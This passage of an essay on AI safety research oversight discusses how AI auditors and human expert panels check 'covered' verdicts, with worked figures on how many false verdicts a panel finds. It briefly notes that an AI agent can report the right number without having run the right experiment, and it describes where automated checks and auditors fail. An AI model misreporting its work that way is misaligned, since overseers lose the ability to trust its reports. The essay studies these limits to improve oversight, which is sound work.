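Inserted errors may not resemble those that researchers make, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) warns that inserted errors can be esoteric or unnatural. But AI auditors have also found real errors. According to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 published theorems into a formal language and reviewed the translations. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 translations and missing assumptions, mostly trivial, in 7 of the original papers.

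*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, in which one AI agent suggests possible errors and another decides which are real. It found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's own review had missed these mistakes and experts confirmed them, although the papers' main conclusions still held. OSVerify also caught an error in a draft proof that had passed twelve rounds of checks by other AI systems. The notes' author works on related agents, and these results don't show how many errors OSVerify misses.

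*Dude* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. Given 20 recent papers and their code, a single AI model found 53% of 55 verified discrepancies between paper and code, and a system of several agents found 82%. Some discrepancies may have gone undetected, so the true rates could be lower.

Automated checks can also pass work that repeats the same error throughout. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested a program that traces each number in a report back to its source. The program flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their sources but none of the 25 in which the report, the results file and the log all contained the same false result. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. A similar program could confirm that an experiment cited for a "covered" verdict exists and that its numbers match, but not that the experiment answers the question.

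Dong also had AI auditors look for faults in ordinary code. Three groups of auditors all missed the same 57 faulty programs, and two AI raters judged that 44 of these failed on behaviour the written specification had left undefined. The analysis was after the fact, but it suggests that AI auditors are weakest where nobody has said what to look for. Questions on an outside list could help if they describe what would count as an answer. For example, "Does the model state known falsehoods when a user instructs it to?" leaves much less for the AI system to interpret than "Is the model honest?"

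A "covered" verdict also depends on the cited result being correct, and AI could save people a lot of time checking that. In *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), human teams tried to reproduce 1,463 published machine learning results. They reproduced 70%, while another 12.5% ran but produced incompatible numbers. AI agents working from the original code then reproduced 76% of the results that people had confirmed, and 93% when they also had repaired code and a guide. *ReproBridge* added an AI auditor because an agent can report the right number without having run the right experiment.

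An agenda review could therefore leave most reruns to AI agents and keep people for deciding whether an experiment answers the question at all.

### A week of checking

Suppose an AI system marks 240 of 300 questions "covered", and 24 of those verdicts are false. A panel of four human experts checks the verdicts, each working 30 hours a week. Each check takes one expert two hours, so the panel checks 60 verdicts a week. The experts recognise 80% of the false verdicts they check.

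In the first week, a random sample of 60 would include about 6 of the 24 false verdicts, and the panel would recognise about 5. The panel would almost certainly find at least one, and so learn that the AI system's verdicts need more scrutiny, but most of the false verdicts would remain. The next table shows what happens as the list grows.

| "Covered" verdicts | Share of false ones found in a week | Weeks to check them all |
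|---|---|---|
| 240 | 20% | 4 |
| 480 | 10% | 8 |
| 2,400 | 2% | 40 |

The number of papers doesn't appear in the table. If the programme had produced 10,000 papers, reading each for two hours would take the same panel more than three years.

Two hours per check could be optimistic. A verdict might rest on twenty experiments, and the panel would then have to judge how they combine, which Bowkis and colleagues consider especially hard to supervise. If checks took eight hours, the panel would find 5% of the false verdicts in a week instead of 20%. A short summary of the experiments would save time but can hide exclusions.

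An AI auditor could help the panel decide where to look. Suppose it flags half of the false verdicts and a tenth of the correct ones, rates loosely based on the citation results above. It would flag about 34 verdicts, 12 of them false. The panel could check all of these and still have time for a random sample of 26 others. The panel would find about 11 of the 24 false verdicts in the first week, more than twice as many as with random checks alone. The random checks would find only about one of the 11, but they are the panel's only way to estimate how many false verdicts the AI auditor missed.

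### A list that keeps growing

People can do the work that depends on the list only if the list stays short enough to manage. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* shows what a starting list could look like. Members of its alignment team described problems they considered important in about fifteen areas, including monitoring a model's internal states and removing dangerous knowledge from it. None of the ten failures in the Chen study concerns either of these two areas. Anthropic says its list isn't comprehensive, and each area would break down into many questions specific enough for a review.

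New abilities will add more questions, as Bowkis and colleagues expect, and some questions concern combinations. A programme that fixes ten failures separately has ten fixes to test, but also 45 pairs of fixes that could interfere with each other. Research also raises new questions. For example, when Arcadia's agents invented harder tests for their backdoors, someone had to check whether those tests measured the right thing. The list of questions therefore depends partly on the output, though it should grow much more slowly than the output if the team merges similar questions and drops minor ones.

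Old questions may also stay on the list, because an answer about one model may not hold for its successor. The panel in the example could recheck all 240 "covered" verdicts in four weeks. If the developer trained a new model every eight weeks, rechecking would take half of the panel's time. With 480 verdicts, it would take all of the panel's time, and the developer would have to recruit more experts or accept some verdicts about the new model that no human had checked.
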